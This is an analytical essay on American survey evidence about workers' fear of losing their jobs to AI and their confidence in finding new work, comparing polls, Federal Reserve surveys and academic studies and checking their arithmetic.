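People are much less pessimistic about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the 2017 survey by Gallup and Northeastern, 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but only 23% worried about their own. In 2025, 56% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, while 21% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, called this split a "Workforce Paradox" in the 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll. TechSpot reports that the two figures had risen to 70% and 30% a year later.

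People can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in five in a country with 100 workers, all 100 could correctly predict fewer jobs, and 80 could correctly expect to keep theirs. The other 20 would be wrong to expect the same, but their forecast would still have been reasonable if nobody could tell in advance which jobs would go, because each worker would have had an 80% chance of keeping their job.

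Jobs can also disappear without layoffs. If careers last about 40 years, roughly half of today's workers will retire within the 20 years that Pew asks about. Employers could then eliminate a fifth of all jobs by not replacing two in five of these retirees. Current workers could all stay until retirement, and the loss would fall on young people looking for a first job. Many Americans seem to have this in mind. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% of voters were concerned about young people finding fewer job opportunities because of AI.

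People's forecasts for the country and for their own jobs would contradict each other only if the amounts didn't match, for example if workers expected half of all jobs to disappear within five years but put their own risk at 5% on average. Pew and Quinnipiac did not ask how many jobs AI would eliminate, and a person who expects a loss of 1% can answer "fewer".

Some older figures do roughly match. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A new poll reveals what Americans fear about AI taking their jobs*, apparently from 2023, mentions a separate survey in which three in four Americans said their job would still exist in 30 years. If the rest expected theirs to disappear, and nothing replaced those jobs, the forecasts would imply that the country loses about a quarter of its jobs. A majority can therefore feel safe even when everyone's forecasts combined imply a large national loss.

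The gap also looks wider than it is because Gallup and Quinnipiac asked people what they expected for the country but whether they worried about their own jobs. The June 2026 Ipsos poll asked about concern in both cases, and the gap between concern about jobs in some professions and concern about the respondent's household was 22 points.

### Optimism, knowledge and news

The arithmetic shows that the gap could be reasonable, but not that people reached it by reasoning. They may simply think that bad things happen to others. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) helps to show how strong this tendency is, because Pew asked the same people about society and about themselves, with the same answer choices and 20-year period. Pew found that 40% expected AI's impact on society to be negative, and 31% expected the same for themselves.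 This nine-point difference is much smaller than the 40 points between Quinnipiac's two figures for 2026. Unless people are especially optimistic about their jobs, optimism about themselves probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Workers may instead know things about their own jobs that they don't know about other people's. The Center for Growth and Opportunity suggests this explanation for its own poll, in which four in five Americans were worried about AI displacing jobs in general but three in five were "not worried at all" about their own. Its example is long-haul trucking, which looks easy to automate until engineers discover how often a driver has to handle something unexpected. Experienced workers gave lower estimates in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, which offers some support for this explanation. But experienced workers may hold different jobs or underestimate AI, and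 the center acknowledges that its poll result could reflect a blind spot.

In the same February survey by Pew, 19% were not sure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 13% who were not sure how it would affect society. This also counts against the idea that people see their own futures more clearly. But the question covered all of AI's effects, and people could be uncertain about their health care or their children's schooling while knowing their work very well.

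News coverage could widen the gap if it shaped people's view of the country more than their view of their own workplace. Results from the Quinnipiac University Poll partly fit this explanation. Concern about one's own job was essentially unchanged between May 2023 and April 2025, although ChatGPT and its rivals were in the news throughout. Over the following year, however, people became more pessimistic about their own jobs as well as the country's, with concern about one's own job rising by nine points while the national forecast worsened by 14.

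Across the 37 countries in Pew's survey, people who had heard more about AI were more concerned about its effect on jobs, according to TechSpot. The news may have raised their concern, but people who follow AI closely also tend to differ from others in education and occupation. The randomized experiment by Arntz and co-authors is better evidence that information affects concern, because a reassuring research finding lowered it. They did not test whether ordinary news coverage raises concern by a similar amount.

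People also learn about job losses from friends and relatives. In an August 2026 survey of young adults that Berkowitz cites, more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. A share that large doesn't require many losses. If 1% of people had lost a job to AI and each respondent knew 30 people well enough to hear about it, about 26% would know at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰). A worker can therefore have evidence that AI is taking people's jobs long before it threatens her own.

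Pollsters could separate optimism from knowledge by asking workers for three estimates over the same period: their own chance of losing their job to AI, the chance for a typical person in their occupation, and the share of all American jobs that AI will eliminate. Workers who rated their own risk lower than their colleagues' would, on average, be too optimistic. If they gave their colleagues the same low risk but expected heavy losses elsewhere, they would be relying on what they know, or think they know, about their occupation. Asking people in many occupations would show whether those beliefs can all be true, since workers in every occupation can't all be right that the losses will happen in other occupations.

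## How likely workers think they are to lose their own job

Gallup found that 27% of American workers in August 2026 worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Gallup has asked the question since 2017.

Each August, Gallup phones a random sample of adults and asks those with jobs whether they worry about several things happening to them "personally, in the near future", including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology". The question doesn't mention AI. The share who were worried was 13% in 2017, between 15% and 17% in the next three polls, and 22% in 2023 (Gallup, 2023). The 2017 wording was "obsolete or unnecessary", which should have made the question slightly easier to agree with, so the change in wording can't explain the increase.

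The rise over the past year could be partly chance. Gallup interviewed only 507 workers in 2026, with a margin of error of up to ±6 points. If the 2025 sample was about as large, the margin of error for the change is roughly seven points, the same as the rise. The 14-point increase since 2017 is far too large to be chance. In Gallup's February 2026 workforce survey of more than 23,000 employees, the share who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years was also up, from 15% in 2025 to 18%, LatestLY reports.

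Younger workers are more worried than older ones about losing their jobs to technology. Gallup's August figures were 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 and 19% of those aged 45 and over, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), from the Russian news agency Sputnik. The younger group's figure has risen by 24 points since 2017, as reported in *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), from the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani. Older workers may expect to retire before technology threatens their jobs, but this probably explains only part of the gap, because Gallup asked about the near future.

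Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* attributes nearly all of the increase in this fear between 2021 and 2023 to college graduates, among whom it rose from 8% to 20%. In 2026, 29% of graduates and 25% of other workers were worried, a difference well within the margin of error.

Income made a larger difference in 2023. Among workers in households earning under $50,000, 36% worried about technology, compared with 17% in households earning $100,000 or more. But the lower-income workers worried just as much about layoffs in general (37%, compared with 15% of the higher-income group). Some of the fear of technology that Gallup measures may therefore be general insecurity, though the lower-income group included only 80 workers.

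### The Boston Fed's surveys

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked specifically about AI in questions added to the New York Fed's monthly survey in December 2024 and December 2025. Workers rated the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as concern. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 5% to just over 10%.

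The increase is probably real. The monthly survey has about 1,300 respondents, and if around 60% of them had jobs, the margin of error for the change would be about three points. The level is much lower than Gallup's mainly because the answer scales differ. A somewhat worried worker might well choose a 3, which the Boston Fed doesn't count, but in Gallup's poll would have to choose between "worried" and "not worried".

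The researchers also counted a broader group: workers who were concerned about losing their job or earning less because of AI, and those who were considering other work and didn't think they could adapt to AI. This group's share rose from about 11% to 18%.

Concern rose most among people with the most education. In 2024, no respondent with a doctorate or a professional degree was concerned about losing their job to AI. A year later, 14% of those with doctorates and more than 11% of those with professional degrees were. Few Americans have doctorates, so the 14% could be only a few respondents, but the change fits the rise among graduates in Gallup's poll.

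While 10% of workers were concerned about their own job, 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the shares were 3% and 65%. People know their own industry better than the national economy, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why they feel safer than others. However, an industry includes many occupations, and a truck driver may expect AI to replace dispatchers but not drivers.

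Between 37% and 55% of workers in consumer services, leisure services and firm services, where concern was highest (15% to 23%), also expected AI to create new positions.

### A one-in-five chance

Hartley and colleagues asked workers to estimate, from 0 to 100%, their chance of losing their job "due to generative AI in the next two years". In March 2026 the average answer was 20%, with 25% among workers who use generative AI on the job and 18% among those who don't. Earlier waves had left out the second group. The survey ended early for people who had never heard of generative AI, so the 20% average still leaves out some workers, who would probably have given low answers.

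Few workers put their own chance of losing their job near the 20% average. Many see almost no risk, and a large minority see a serious one. Hartley and colleagues found that 53% of workers who don't use generative AI on the job, and 40% of those who do, put their chance below 5%. About a third of workers use it, so just under half of all workers answered below 5%, and the median was probably around 5%. If the answers below 5% averaged 2%, the rest must have averaged about 37% to bring the overall average to 20%.

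This minority matters to the economy whether or not its expectations are right. Earlier studies that Hartley and colleagues cite found that workers change their spending when they expect a layoff, before they lose any income.

### AI compared with every other cause

The New York Fed's survey asks workers for the chance of losing their job for any reason over the next 12 months. The average was 14.59% in April 2026, according to YCharts' *US Job Separation Expectations* (2026). If the risk is the same in the second year, the chance over two years is

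1 − (1 − 0.146)² = 1 − 0.854² = 27%.

By this calculation, generative AI would account for about three quarters (20/27) of the job losses that workers expect, leaving only a quarter for recessions, company closures, mergers, poor performance and all other causes.

The true ratio could be even less plausible, because the formula assumes that all workers face the same risk. If one worker in ten were certain to lose their job within a year, and the other nine each had a 5.1% chance per year, the one-year average would still be 14.6%, but only 19% would lose a job at least once in two years. That is less than the 20% that workers attribute to AI alone.

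The New York Fed series also casts doubt on the 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years that workers reported to Hartley and colleagues. In the nine months up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers put their chance of losing their job within a year at 11.5% on average. In the 12 months to April 2026, they put it at 14.4%, close to the long-term average of 14.15%. A 20% chance over two years is about 10.6% per year, and combining that with the 11.5% from 2022 would give roughly 21%. Even if AI caused the entire rise of about three points, it would imply that workers see a 6% to 7% chance of losing their job to AI over two years, about a third of the 20%.

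Gallup's results show a similar mismatch. Between 2017 and 2026, worry about technology rose by 14 points, but worry about layoffs rose by only five, from 19% to the 24% that Sputnik reports. More workers now worry about technology making their job obsolete than about being laid off, even though obsolescence is one reason for layoffs. Some may expect their employer to move them to other work rather than lay them off. Worry about layoffs has been higher in hard times, at 31% in 2009 and 27% in summer 2020.

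Naming AI in the question probably made people give it too much weight. It is less likely that the results differ because workers came to see other risks as smaller while AI grew, or because the New York Fed surveys household heads rather than Dynata's panel members. The 20% is best read as a sign of how seriously workers take AI when a survey mentions it, and is a poor estimate of how many jobs they expect AI to take when they consider all the risks they face.

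The paper is inconsistent in how it compares AI with other causes of job loss. Its introduction says that fear of AI "rivals" the expected chance of losing a job for any reason, which it puts at 16% to 18% per year, but the AI figure covers two years. The 16% to 18% also looks too high. The New York Fed's monthly average stayed below 16% in all 50 months from March 2022 to April 2026, and a later passage of the paper gives 13% for 2024.

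According to the same passage, a government survey found that 16% of workers lost a job within a year. Yet according to the conclusion, the 20% for AI "slightly exceeds" the actual two-year rate of job loss from all causes. At 16% per year, the two-year rate would be 29% (1 − 0.84²). The two-year rate could be below 20% only if fewer than 4% of all workers lost a job for the first time in the second year.

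### Do people who use AI fear it more?

Surveys disagree on whether using AI makes people more afraid for their jobs. In Hartley's survey, AI users gave higher probabilities of job loss than non-users. In a survey by the trade publication PYMNTS (*54% of US Workers Wary of GenAI’s Impact on Jobs, Report Finds*), 50% of people who used generative AI at least weekly feared that it could eventually eliminate their job, compared with 24% of people unfamiliar with it. But in Anthropic's Public Record survey, people who used AI daily at work were less worried about job loss than people who didn't use it. A May 2026 survey of workers by CNBC (2026) and SurveyMonkey found both reactions.

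| Survey | What people reported | Frequent or workplace users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley and colleagues | Average chance of losing own job to generative AI within two years | 25% | 18% of non-users at work |
| PYMNTS | Fear that generative AI could eventually eliminate own job | 50% | 24% of people unfamiliar with it |
| CNBC | AI makes own job feel less secure | 24% | 19% of all workers |
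| Anthropic | Worry about job loss | 54% | 70% of non-users |

The surveys in which users are more fearful asked about the respondent's own job, while Anthropic listed "job loss" as a possible harm without saying whose. Someone whose work depends on AI could therefore feel that it threatens their own job and still worry less about job loss across the country.

This can't be the whole explanation, because AI users were also gloomier than others about the country in the New York Fed's February 2024 survey. In that survey, 31% of respondents had used a generative AI tool. Among those users, 43% expected such tools to reduce the number of jobs, but only 10% expected AI to replace their own, according to WCBM's *4 in 10 Americans Say AI Will Reduce Jobs*. Users were also more likely than non-users to expect inequality to grow, even after the researchers accounted for other traits. People who tried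 these tools that early may have differed from the much larger group using them by late 2025.

Anthropic also surveyed everyone aged 16 and over, whereas Hartley compared only workers. People who use AI daily at work all have jobs, but non-users include people looking for one. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact*, on the June 2026 poll for Groundwork Collaborative, reports that unemployed people were more likely than employed people to feel that AI was already harming their line of work. Including them among the non-users would make users look less worried by comparison, even if using AI had no effect on anyone's level of worry.

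Most people who use AI at work have at least some choice about it, so users may have differed from non-users before they started. Ipsos' *Topline & Methodology* (2026), on the same poll, shows that 51% of 512 workers who use AI do so only or mostly because they choose to, while 14% do so only or mostly because their employer requires it. Sanders (2026), in an article on Gallup's February survey, reports that many non-users prefer to work without AI, object to it on ethical grounds or worry about privacy. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, notes that AI users were already more likely to hold good jobs, which should make them less fearful. Some workers may also start using AI because they already fear falling behind.

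Liberty Street Economics likewise noted that the New York Fed's 2024 results can't show whether pessimists are more likely to try AI, whether trying it makes people pessimistic, or whether something else explains both.

Hartley and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing users with similar users. Within the same broad occupational group, and after adjusting for age, sex, race and education, workers put their chance of losing their job to AI 3.2 points higher for each additional ten hours a week they used it. The relationship is statistically strong but not large. The median user spends five hours a week on AI, so if the same rate applied from zero hours upward, that user's estimate would be only 1.6 points higher than a non-user's. The actual gap is seven points, which suggests that most of it comes from other differences between users and non-users or their jobs.

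The researchers think workers learn how much of their work AI can do by using it. As evidence, they report that users with above-median fear were more likely than the less fearful to use AI for programming (17% vs. 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% vs. 49%). They argue that a worker may see AI as help when it drafts an email, but sees it doing the core of the job when it writes a program.

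The writing gap is large, but the figures for software developers don't fit the theory that seeing AI do the core of their work makes people fear losing their jobs. AI is especially good at programming, so if the theory were right, developers who use AI at work should be far more afraid than other users. They put their chance of losing their job to AI at 26.4% on average, barely higher than the 25% for all users.

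The Boston Fed's results suggest that how well AI works for a person matters more. Its researchers estimated workers' chance of fearing job loss, adjusting for income, industry, age and other traits. The chance was about 6% both for workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive and for those who strongly disagreed, but 21% for those who neither agreed nor disagreed. This last group was also the most likely to report new and unmanageable expectations at work (19%, compared with 9% of those who strongly agreed).

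The researchers infer that people in the middle have reason to feel replaceable because they have handed some tasks to AI without gaining much. This explanation is reasonable, but the workers who gained most were only 6% of the sample, probably a few dozen people. Workers who feel secure for other reasons may also find it easier to say that AI helps them.

In the CNBC survey, 24% of daily or weekly users said AI made their job feel less secure and 27% said more secure. If using AI pushes people in both directions, a survey's result depends on how it asks about the risk. A worker who thought she had a 3% chance of losing her job can lower her estimate by only three points, but she can raise it by 40. The average probability will therefore rise even when as many users feel reassured as alarmed. In a survey that counts worried people, the two groups could cancel out. This doesn't fully explain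 Hartley's result, because users were also less likely than non-users to put their risk below 5%.

Workers who use AI a lot see more risk to their own jobs than other workers do, but nobody has yet shown that using it is the main reason. Interviewing the same workers before and after they start using AI would be a much better test, especially if an employer gave some of them access at random.

### Occupational exposure

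Hartley and colleagues found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI put their chance of losing their job to it at 21%, compared with 16% in less exposed occupations. They measured exposure using ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, who judged for each task whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. These ratings are based on descriptions of the work, so unlike the results on AI use, they don't depend on who chooses to use AI.

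A five-point gap in average answers is small, given that office workers and people in manual trades face very different risks from a program that produces text and code. Workers may not know how exposed they are, or they may believe that AI will change their work without eliminating it.

The industry differences in the CNBC survey fit the ratings better. In technology, 37% of workers said AI made their job feel less secure, compared with 25% in finance and business services and 9% in construction and skilled trades. The Boston Fed, however, found concern highest in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%), where much of the work is done in person. Its samples for individual industries are small. Low pay and insecure hours may also make these workers more anxious about any threat, as the income figures in Gallup's 2023 poll suggest.

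### Job postings and layoffs

To find out whether the fears were coming true, Hartley and colleagues tested whether exposed occupations had lost ground since ChatGPT appeared. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in more exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones. The equation is

y = α + δ + β × (D × Post) + ε,

where y is an outcome for one occupation in one month, such as the number of job postings. The term α captures permanent differences between occupations, and δ captures whatever affects all occupations in a given month, such as a recession. D is the occupation's exposure to AI, Post is 1 from December 2022 onward and 0 before, and ε is what remains unexplained. If AI reduces hiring, β for job postings should be negative.

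The method works only if exposed and unexposed occupations would have followed the same path without ChatGPT. For moves into unemployment, the researchers found no sign that the paths had diverged before ChatGPT. For D, they used the AI adoption rate predicted by an occupation's exposure instead of actual adoption, because companies in trouble may push their staff to use AI to cut costs.

None of the main results differed clearly from zero. For every ten points of predicted adoption, job postings fell by 2.7% (standard error 2.7) relative to other occupations. The share of workers who moved from a job into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 points (standard error 0.12), compared with an overall rate of about 1.1%. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8%, or a rise of more than about 0.37 points in the monthly share moving into unemployment.

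Hartley and colleagues conclude that this rules out anything close to the large-scale displacement people fear. But the limits apply to each ten points of adoption, so they are looser than that suggests. An extra 0.37 points per month adds up to 8.5% of workers over two years (1 − 0.9963²⁴), and the typical worker's occupation has a predicted adoption rate of about 33%. Compared with a hypothetical occupation without any AI, the upper limit for that worker's occupation would be about 1.2 points per month, or a quarter of workers over two years, which is more than the 20% that workers expect.

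Such an outcome is very unlikely because only about 1.1% of workers become unemployed each month for any reason, and AI would have to cause nearly all of those cases. This overall rate is therefore stronger evidence against mass displacement so far than the comparison between occupations, which is more useful for showing that any harm was not heavily concentrated in exposed work.

One alternative test, which measured exposure with an Anthropic score based on how people actually use AI, did find harm. Job postings fell by about 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers distrust this result because AI use may be highest where companies were already cutting costs. That objection is fair, but a score based on actual use may also identify the affected occupations better than ratings of what language models could do in theory.

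The job-posting data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025. Workers' forecasts from March 2026 run until March 2028, so these tests can't show that the forecasts were wrong, only that workers had become afraid before many of them could have seen AI eliminate jobs. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are mistaken or just early.

### Young workers

Hartley and colleagues cite three 2025 studies that report negative effects on young or entry-level workers: one by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, one by Liu and co-authors, and one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger.

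These findings can be true even if no effect is visible overall. If workers under 25 made up a tenth of an occupation and their employment fell by 15%, the occupation's total employment would fall by only 1.5%, which Hartley's tests could easily miss. Employers can also cut entry-level jobs by hiring fewer people, which doesn't raise the number of workers moving into unemployment.

Younger workers are therefore right that their risk is higher than older workers', though not necessarily about how much higher. But Gallup and Hartley both ask people with jobs about losing them. If AI mainly keeps young people from getting a first job, neither sample includes those most affected, and the young workers who did find a job may be safer than they think.

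### What workers say has happened

Jeff Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 employed adults from July 30 to August 4, 2026. In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Dixon reports that about 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. Roughly 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labeling data for AI systems, and 9% had received a promotion they believed was related to AI.

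The 3% leaves out everyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another, because Dixon surveyed only people with jobs. The unemployment rate was 4.1% when the survey began. Even if every unemployed person had lost their job to AI, the share of the labor force that had lost a job to AI would be about 7%. That figure still excludes people who have stopped looking for work. But YouGov's panel is opt-in, so careless "yes" answers could make up a large part of the 3%.

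The share of laid-off workers who blame AI depends on whether a survey asks if it was the main reason or only played a role. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that only 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* describes a mid-2025 survey that asked 139 people who had lost a job in the past year whether AI or automation had "played a role". Of these, 4% said it had replaced their role, 9% said it had reduced the need for it, and 14% were unsure. With so few respondents, the combined 13% could be off by several points. Workers also often can't know why they lost a job, since an employer may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to the people it dismisses.

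In the same Gallup data, 62% of laid-off workers had not used AI, and Revell's headline comes from that figure. About half of all workers don't use AI, so non-users do seem to lose their jobs more often. That is no reason to think learning AI would have saved their jobs, because AI users tend to have better jobs to begin with.

Employers have overestimated AI's effect too, even though they decide how many people to hire. In a 2025 global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39%.

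For workers' average forecast to come true, about 20 in every 100 would have to lose their job to generative AI between March 2026 and March 2028. Dixon's respondents reported losses of 3% in a little over three and a half years. At that pace, fewer than two in every 100 would lose their job in two years. The pace may well increase, because AI agents can now do far more than they could for most of those three and a half years, but it would have to be more than ten times as fast to match the forecast.

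## How confident workers are of finding another job

In December 2025, American workers gave themselves a 43.1% chance, on average, of finding a job within three months if they lost their current one. This was the lowest figure since the New York Fed began asking in June 2013. By September 2026, the average had risen slightly, to 46%.

The bank asks employed people to answer as if they had lost their jobs today, so their answers don't depend on how likely they are to lose them. A tenured professor may be almost certain of keeping her job and still give herself only a 10% chance of replacing it that quickly.

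The question covers accepting a job as well as finding one, as the bank's economists Armantier, Topa and colleagues explained when the survey was new. A laid-off engineer who could start at a supermarket tomorrow, but would hold out for an engineer's pay, can truthfully answer 20%. In July 2024, the lowest annual wage respondents would accept for a new job averaged $81,147, up from a year earlier, according to Liberty Street Economics. If people start holding out for higher pay, their expectation of finding a job can fall even though employers are hiring as much as before.

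The question does not mention AI, so respondents have to weigh everything that could help or hinder their search. It also doesn't specify a kind of job, so an engineer who expects to return to engineering and one who expects to drive a delivery van can both answer 80%. The average therefore can't show how many people expect to change occupations.

### The fall since 2022

The monthly figures in YCharts' *US Job Finding Expectations* give these yearly averages.

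| Year | Average | Highest month | Lowest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.0% | 58.2% (November) | 55.7% (January) |
| 2023 | 56.3% | 57.9% (February) | 55.2% (April) |
| 2024 | 52.7% | 56.0% (October) | 50.2% (December) |
| 2025 | 48.6% | 51.5% (January) | 43.1% (December) |

In 2022 and 2023, workers' confidence was above its long-term average of 54.2%, and nearly all of the decline came afterwards. CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer Expectations* gives a peak of 63.7% in June 2019. That figure needs checking, because CEIC's median for the same series, 60.3%, is too high to be compatible with YCharts' average.

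A single month's average can mislead. *Americans haven't been this pessimistic about finding a new job* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the August 2025 average of 44.9% was then a record low. It was 5.8 points below July's, but the average regained 2.5 points in September. The margin of error for an average is 1.96 × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of answers. If about 780 of the survey's 1,300 respondents have jobs and their answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, σ is 29 points and the margin is about ±2 points before weighting. The fall of more than eight points between the 2022 and 2025 averages is far too large to be chance.

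Workers' average confidence that they could find another job stayed low in 2026. It was 44.0% in February, down 1.6 points from January (New York Fed, *Labor Market Expectations Soften Slightly, but Delinquency Expectations Improve*, 2026). It was 43.7% in May (Quartz, 2026) and 46% in September (Brown and Rothschild, *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, 2026). It rose again in October, but people in the same survey were more convinced that national unemployment would rise than at any time since April 2020 (Derby, *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, 2026).

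Less advantaged workers seem to have lost the most confidence. Respondents with household incomes below $100,000 drove the 4.2-point drop in December 2025, which was steepest among people over 60 and those with a high school education or less, according to the New York Fed's *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (2026). The margin of error is about ±4 points for a group that makes up a quarter of the workers surveyed, so one month's change is weak evidence. But Liberty Street Economics also described a sharp decline in job-finding expectations in May 2026 among the groups where food insecurity had risen most, including households with lower incomes, less education or young children.

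### Losing a job and not replacing it

A worker who loses a job but quickly finds another may suffer little. The more serious risk is losing a job and still having none three months later, and the New York Fed's two questions allow a rough estimate of how likely workers think this is. In December 2025, they put their chance of losing their job within a year at 15.2% on average. Multiplying that by the chance of not finding another gives

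0.152 × (1 − 0.431) = 8.6%.

In November 2022, workers saw an 11.7% risk of losing their job and a 58.2% chance of replacing it, so the same calculation gives 4.9%. The result would have risen to 6.3% if only the risk of job loss had changed since then, and to 6.7% if only the job-finding expectation had changed. Falling confidence in finding a job therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the increase. Poleg's *Worker Anxiety Index (W-AI)* uses the same formula for a monthly index and also finds that job-finding expectations have driven the recent rise. By February 2026 the figure had fallen to 7.7% because workers saw less risk of losing their job.

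The 8.6% figure comes from multiplying two averages, which is correct only if people's answers to the two questions are unrelated. Suppose half of workers put their risk of losing their job at 25% and their chance of replacing it at 30%, while the other half put these at 5.4% and 56.2%. The averages would match those of December 2025, but the average chance of losing a job and not replacing it would be 9.9%. If the workers at greater risk had the better prospects, it would be 7.4%. The first case is more realistic, since people with low incomes worried more about layoffs in Gallup's 2023 poll, and people with lower incomes drove the December fall in job-finding expectations in the New York Fed's survey.

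The calculation also assumes that finding a job would be as easy after a layoff next autumn as it is today. Many layoffs happen in recessions, when few employers are hiring, so this assumption probably makes the estimate too low.

Confidence varies much more between individual workers than averages show. Manski and Straub's *Worker Perceptions of Job Insecurity in the Mid-1990s* found that workers' expectations about the outcome of a job search varied widely. Age, schooling, sex, race and type of employer together explained only a small part of the differences in how insecure workers felt.

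### Survey questions in words

Americans have also become more worried about other people's job searches. Brown and Rothschild report that 48% of adults told Pew in early October 2026 that they were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, up from 27% in July 2022. The largest jump was from 31% in January 2024 to 40% that September. The New York Fed's average fell by only 1.5 points over those months, so people began to worry about others well before they lost much confidence in their own prospects.

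The General Social Survey, which NORC has run since 1972, has long asked workers how easy it would be to find a job with another employer at about the same pay and benefits. This is stricter than the New York Fed's question, because a worse-paid job doesn't count. A factory worker who earns more than any other local employer would pay might answer "not easy at all" and still tell the New York Fed she has an 80% chance of finding a job, since she would take a pay cut if she had to. But the General Social Survey question sets no deadline and doesn't ask people to imagine being out of work, so it also covers people who would take their time searching while still employed. It is about changing employers, which doesn't necessarily mean changing occupations.

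The Conference Board's monthly survey covers both current and expected conditions. In December 2025, 20.8% of consumers said jobs were hard to get, a share that has been lower only in a few brief periods of the survey's 59 years, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Americans Are Right to Be Worried About the Labor Market* (2026). But 27.4% expected fewer jobs in six months, a level rarely seen outside recessions. The same split appeared in July 2026, when the board's index of present conditions rose by 6.8 points and its index of expectations fell by 5.8, according to Axios' *Perplexing labor market views* (2026).

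The December figure for jobs being hard to get seems inconsistent with the New York Fed's record low that month. One reason is that the Conference Board offers an answer between "plentiful" and "hard to get", which suits people who see some openings but not many. People may also think that jobs are available in general but not for someone of their age or with their skills.

### How accurate the expectations are

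*Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?* (Audoly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the New York Fed's survey answers with what happened to people in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. The government interviews many of the same people in consecutive months, so economists can calculate a job-finding rate, which is the share of unemployed people who have a job the next month.

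That rate was about 30% a month in January 2023 and 25% in January 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026). To compare it with workers' answers, it has to cover three months. If an unemployed person has the same chance f every month, the chance of finding a job within three months is

1 − (1 − f)³.

| | Actual rate over three months | Workers' expectation |
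|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 66% | 58% |
| January 2026 | 58% | 46% |
| Change | −8 points | −12 points |

By this rough measure, workers were right that finding a job had become harder, but they underestimated their chances in both years, and by more in 2026.

However, the formula overstates the actual rate because unemployed people don't all have the same chance of finding a job. If half of them had a 40% chance each month and half had 10%, the average would still be 25%, but only 53% would find a job within three months. That would cut the 2026 gap from 12 points to about seven. The government also counts people who return to their old employer after a temporary layoff, and respondents imagining a permanent loss would probably leave them out. But people who have just lost a job usually find work faster than those who have been unemployed for a long time, so the rate for all unemployed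 people may understate the chances of someone newly laid off.

Workers may also be too pessimistic about losing their jobs. The Australian study *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021) found that workers typically overestimated the probability of job loss, whether they thought it was high or low, and that voluntary resignations didn't explain the difference. In the United States, about 1.1% of workers go from a job to unemployment each month, or at most 12% over a year. If 42% of them still had no job three months later, that would be about 5% of workers, compared with the 8.6% implied by the survey answers.

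Workers' expectations of finding or losing a job have also been slow to reflect changes in the real risks. *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (Du, Monninger and colleagues, 2025) found this by comparing those expectations with forecasts that a machine-learning model could have made from the data available at the time. The comparison goes back to 1978, but the New York Fed's survey began only in 2013, so the researchers had to estimate what people would have answered in earlier years.

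The timing of the recent fall in confidence is consistent with workers updating their expectations slowly. The actual job-finding rate peaked around January 2023, but workers' expectations barely moved that year and dropped in 2024 and 2025. Slow updating doesn't explain why expectations eventually fell further than the actual rate. Something other than people's real chances of finding work probably lowered their confidence too, and news about AI is one possible cause.

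### People already looking for work

Mueller and co-authors found in 2021 that unemployed people, by contrast, were too optimistic on average about finding a job, especially those who had been out of work for a long time. Job seekers did not lower their expectations as their search went on. Still, those who gave themselves a better chance did find jobs faster.

The researchers used this link to study why people who have been unemployed longer are less likely to find work in a given month. Long unemployment may itself reduce people's chances, or people with better chances may find jobs sooner. Suppose half of a group has a 50% chance of finding a job each month and the other half has a 10% chance. In the first month 30% of the group find jobs, in the second 24% of those who remain do, and in the third 19%, although nobody's chances have changed. Comparing people's expectations with whether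 they found work helps show how much their chances differed from the start, as Liberty Street Economics explains. Mueller and co-authors concluded that these differences explained most of the decline in the job-finding rate.

*Updating about Yourself by Learning about the Market* (He and Kircher, 2023) also used the New York Fed's survey but found that job seekers become less hopeful the longer they are unemployed. Their perceived chance of finding a job fell by about 20% with each month of unemployment, so someone who started at 50% would be at 40% after one month and 32% after two. The disagreement may come from the assumptions researchers make when they interpret the answers. Job seekers estimate their chance over several months, so researchers have to infer how people expect that chance to change from month to month.

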